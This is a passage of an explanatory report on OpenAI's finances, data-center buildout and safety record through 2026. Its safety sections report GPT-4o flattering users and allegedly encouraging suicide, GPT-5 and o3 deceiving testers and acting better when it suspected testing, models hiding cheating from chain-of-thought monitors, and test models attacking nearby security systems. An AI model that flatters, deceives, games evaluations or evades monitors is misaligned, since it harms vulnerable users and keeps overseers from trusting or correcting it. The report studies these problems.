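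That comparison makes the contract look worse than it is, because the payments don't begin until 2027. They should also start below the average and rise later, since most of Oracle's sites won't be complete before the end of 2028. By October 2026 OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $50 billion. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion for 2027. A $60 billion payment would take 57 percent of that, and OpenAI would still have to pay Microsoft, Amazon and its own staff.

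The forecast requires revenue to triple in a year, from an expected $35 billion in 2026. Investors have some reason to be wary of it. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, noted that the $50 billion figure was $20 billion lower than the one OpenAI had given investors a month earlier.

OpenAI's losses have grown along with its sales.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
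|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | $2.37 |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | $1.60 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $13.5 billion | $1.35 |

The 2026 loss includes stock-based pay. OpenAI gave investors an adjusted figure of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before. Losses are shrinking relative to sales, but slowly for a company that plans to spend so much more. A larger figure for 2025, a net loss of $38.5 billion, also circulated widely, but it is a poor guide to what OpenAI spent because it includes a $41.55 billion non-cash charge for changes in the value of investors' conversion rights and warrants.

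### Where the money came from

OpenAI's largest investment of 2025 came from SoftBank, which agreed in March to lead a $40 billion round, supplying $30 billion itself and finding other investors for the rest. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year, and the attorneys general were still reviewing the restructuring plan. OpenAI reportedly meant to put about $18 billion of the money into Stargate, so SoftBank was indirectly paying for much of OpenAI's share of the venture as well as its own. The recapitalization in October met the condition, and SoftBank paid the remainder in December.

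In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a valuation of $500 billion. None of the money went to the company, but the sale set a price that OpenAI could cite in later negotiations.

At the end of 2025 OpenAI had a little under $25 billion in cash. It could use up to $45 billion in 2026, and at that rate it would have run out in just over half a year without new money. In March 2026 it announced $122 billion in commitments at a valuation of $852 billion. On paper that covers 2026 and also 2027, in which it could use another $40 billion. But $35 billion of Amazon's share came with conditions, and the largest computing bills fall due later.

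The next round went less well. In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion after some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI stocks, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI had received about $11 billion by early November. At the start of December it extended the deadline for investors to join, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*. Its competitor Anthropic, which draws on many of the same investors, had listed its shares on November 19 after an operating loss of only $567 million in the third quarter. Investors were still prepared to value OpenAI at two and a half times the price of a year earlier, so the trouble came more from a limit to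 how fast the price could rise than from a loss of confidence.

OpenAI had planned to sell shares to the public much sooner. It filed confidential draft papers in June 2026, and *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September Altman moved the listing to 2027, saying it was an "ill-advised moment to go public", as quoted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026). OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, about when the Oracle payments begin.

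### Sites abroad and lobbying at home

In May 2025 OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a program to help governments build data centers and adopt its products. The largest project is a 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi, built by the Emirati company G42, with the first 0.2 GW planned for 2026. OpenAI announced smaller projects in Norway and Britain later in 2025, but paused the British one in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation. The program makes more sense as a search for electricity, capital and customers than as a way to spread "democratic AI", as OpenAI presented it, because it includes a partnership with the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

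OpenAI also wanted help from Washington. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, arguing that differing state rules would slow American companies in competing with China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In October OpenAI asked the administration to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers. A few days later its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might backstop the financing of chips. Friar soon withdrew the remark, and Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers. A tax credit would also move part of the cost to taxpayers, however, so the distinction is narrower than Altman made it sound.

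### What OpenAI's partners had built by late 2026

By April 2026, all seven US sites that Epoch AI counted showed signs of construction or land clearing. Together they would provide more than 9 GW by 2029, enough to match all the AI computing power in the world at the end of 2025. Only Abilene was running. Epoch AI first estimated its capacity at 0.6 GW, then halved that to 0.3 GW five days later, after a post by Oracle (*Changelog*, 2026). Fifteen months after the White House announcement, OpenAI had about 3 percent of the planned capacity.

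That percentage understates the progress, because data centers take years to build and then open one building at a time. Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach 0.6 GW in late May and its last two buildings to start up in November, four months later than its previous estimate. If that schedule held, the site now runs at its full 1.2 GW, or about an eighth of the total. Most of the other sites should finish in late 2028, which leaves Stargate almost no room for delay if it is to meet its four-year schedule.

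OpenAI had dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW by April 2026, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 0.9 GW site. OpenAI said it would put the capacity elsewhere, and its later projects in Georgia and Ohio suggest that it meant it. But they do not bring the original target closer, since the first 0.8 GW in Ohio should open in 2028 and construction there will continue until 2032.

Local opposition has become another obstacle. Lordstown, Ohio, the smallest of the seven sites, has banned future data centers, and residents have fought the one in Michigan. In November 2026 OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future US campuses that it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*. That wording would exclude a leased campus like the one in Ohio, although OpenAI also proposed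 rules to protect residents no matter who builds a campus.

The campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will probably be among the next to open. Construction was well underway in October 2026, and in November the state approved a 2.6 GW gas power plant for it. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) explains that the previous permit, for 0.7 GW, covered less than half of what the campus needs. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised during the campaign to pause all data center permits until the state has new safeguards. The Shackelford County campus already has its permit, but later projects in Texas may have to wait.

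## What did GPT-5 and ChatGPT's troubles show about OpenAI's safety practice?

In 2025 OpenAI had detailed rules for AI models that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, but much weaker checks on how ChatGPT responded to people who confided in it. The worst harm that came to light that year arose in ordinary conversations. ChatGPT flattered its users, and several families said it had encouraged a relative's suicide.

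### The rules for dangerous models

OpenAI uses its own Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three capabilities, each with two danger levels.

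| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery of useful security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on its own |
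| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI requires only tighter security for a model rated High in self-improvement. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because it could do damage before release. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be, so it promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and the nonprofit's SSC oversees the decisions.

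OpenAI's 2025 revision of its safety framework dropped persuasion from the list of tracked risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI reasoned that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It kept a separate ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

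OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium risk levels, which it said had played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argued that the levels had still helped people think about how capable each model was. That loss seems minor, since OpenAI was already free to release Medium-risk models.

A more important clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause is partly reasonable, because refusing to explain something dangerous protects nobody if another chatbot explains it freely. But the condition on overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless,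 and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards. That is partly fair, since OpenAI must now write a report on how well a dangerous model's safeguards work. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review, noted that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to a Critical model.

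### The first Critical model

That gap became urgent in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it was developing. The July breach of Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, had already led OpenAI to tighten its controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company imposed a two-week pause on some training of models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

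OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer. OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added filters to catch what got through. It also tested whether the models would attack nearby security systems instead of solving an assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

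The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI instead paused the work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued some other work while it developed the safeguards. This was not a full halt, but it did delay OpenAI's most advanced model.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. No finished version seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI (2026) had already published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet European and Californian legal requirements. It covers harmful manipulation, which brings part of the persuasion risk back into OpenAI's rules.

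Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had at the end of July disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for each type of risk report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks, so the disagreement is mainly about whether they still count as a team.

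### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

On April 25, 2025, ten days after revising the framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was markedly sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

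OpenAI shapes how a model talks partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably favored flattery. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

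OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before the release. The update did well on automated tests, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it, but this was weak evidence because the trial measured much the same approval that the new training signal rewarded.

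The best warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers. Some felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, although they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to favorable numbers than to the testers' impressions.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavior problems block a release, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgment. The Preparedness Framework would probably not have caught the problem even if it had still covered persuasion, because OpenAI designed it for catastrophes, whereas flattery harms people one at a time.

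### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on the model's safety tests, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on how complex the request is, whether it needs tools such as web search, and whether the user has asked the model to think hard. The router learns from users' behavior, including when they switch models themselves. It broke down on launch day, and Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent than it was.

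OpenAI also changed how it trained models to handle dangerous requests. Earlier models learned either to help fully or to refuse. That works badly in fields such as biology, where the same question can come from a student or a terrorist. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge whether its answer would be safe, whatever the user's apparent intent, and to help as much as it safely could. It might explain a process in general terms but leave out the detailed steps. The company asked 25 specialists in defense, intelligence and security to try to plan violent attacks with the GPT-5 reasoning model and its predecessor, o3, without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-5 safer 65 percent of the time. GPT-5's fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two kinds of forbidden content, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's reviewers considered the sexual content low in severity.

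OpenAI rated GPT-5's reasoning model High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, partly to prepare for stronger models. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and the biosecurity group SecureBio found it about as capable as o3. Because of the rating, OpenAI added a fast filter that picks out conversations about biology and a second model that determines whether the user may see the answer.

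GPT-5 was much less deceptive than o3, although it still misled people fairly often under pressure. These are the shares of responses or test runs that the testers classed as deceptive:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Apollo Research's tests of covert or deceptive behavior | 8% | 4% |

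The first three results probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar situations and rewarded it for admitting failure. Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deceptive AI, also found that GPT-5 often reasoned about whether it was being tested. It did so less often in runs where it acted deceptively, which suggests it sometimes behaved better because it thought it was being tested.

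METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to be capable of copying itself and surviving outside its developers' control. Those results are now out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

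METR also warned that it got access too late to prevent some of the dangers it was testing for. A model capable of sabotage or escape could have caused harm inside OpenAI before outside testing began. The breach in July 2026, which began during OpenAI's own testing, showed that this was a practical problem.

Much of OpenAI's safety research in 2025 concerned the reasoning that models write out before they answer, called their chain of thought. In March its researchers found that a second model could catch cheating by reading this reasoning, but that punishing the first model for suspicious thoughts taught it to hide them and keep cheating. In a sample of conversations typical of real use, such a monitor flagged deception in about 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's. In a separate check, 81 percent of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84 percent of the deceptive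 cases. False alarms probably make up a larger share of flags in real use if deception is rarer there than in the check. OpenAI admitted in 2026 that it had not monitored all training and other runs in which models used tools. It has since required monitoring for all such training and testing of its most capable models, which adds about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored runs use.

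### The year's other releases

Other releases also carried risks. OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January and the more capable ChatGPT agent in July. ChatGPT agent was the first product it treated as High for biological risk. In August it released two gpt-oss models whose weights anyone can download and modify. It could not withdraw them if they proved dangerous, so before release it trained a version of the larger one for biological and cyber misuse, and concluded that even this version fell short of High. In September it released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app. Users soon made fake videos of dead celebrities, and OpenAI blocked those of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. In December, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on many tests, Altman declared a "code red" and postponed other projects, including advertising,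 to improve ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that he also wanted to make better use of signals from users, the kind of training data that had contributed to the flattery in April.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, while others missed it as a companion and found GPT-5 cold. Within a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

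OpenAI had reason to want to retire GPT-4o, which was more sycophantic than GPT-5. Even after the April rollback, GPT-4o scored 0.145 on the company's sycophancy test, where lower is better, against 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early trials with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying ones. Despite knowing this, OpenAI restored GPT-4o because its customers wanted it.

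OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. With ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, that could mean several hundred thousand people, probably including many of those most attached to the model.

### The lawsuits over suicide and child safety

By then GPT-4o was at the center of several lawsuits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, alleging that the chatbot had discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a suicide note. They also said that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that no one had intervened. In October they added a claim that OpenAI had weakened its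 rules on conversations about suicide before his death.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November. It said that Raine had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by using ChatGPT without parental consent and getting around its safeguards. The first point could matter a great deal, because his parents have to show that ChatGPT contributed to his death. The argument about terms of use is weaker, since OpenAI could easily foresee that teenagers would ignore them. On the day the Raines sued, the company had also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

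Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, and the other three alleged that ChatGPT had caused delusions or other psychological harm. In December the estate of a Connecticut woman, Suzanne Adams, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the paranoid beliefs of the son who killed her.

OpenAI introduced parental controls on September 29, 2025. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as memory. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it detects signs of serious distress. But the teenager has to agree to the link and can end it, in which case OpenAI notifies the parent. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behavior so it could apply protections for minors without relying on parents.

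In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimate of how many people might be at risk. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate is uncertain because such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and it does not imply that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

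The same month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced poor responses in such sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. Such a large improvement, in a version released only two months after GPT-5, suggests that OpenAI could have done much of this work earlier if it had given mental health the same priority as biological risk.

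In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were still reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, wrote to the company about deaths linked to ChatGPT and demanded better protection for children. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on October 14. Their attorneys general accused the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They alleged that the chatbot had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. By then OpenAI also faced more than a dozen private suits.

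OpenAI replied that it had industry-leading protections for different ages and wanted to work with the states on rules for all AI companies. Its parental controls and age estimates support that reply with respect to its current practice, but they do less to address complaints about its earlier conduct, because OpenAI introduced both after Raine's death.
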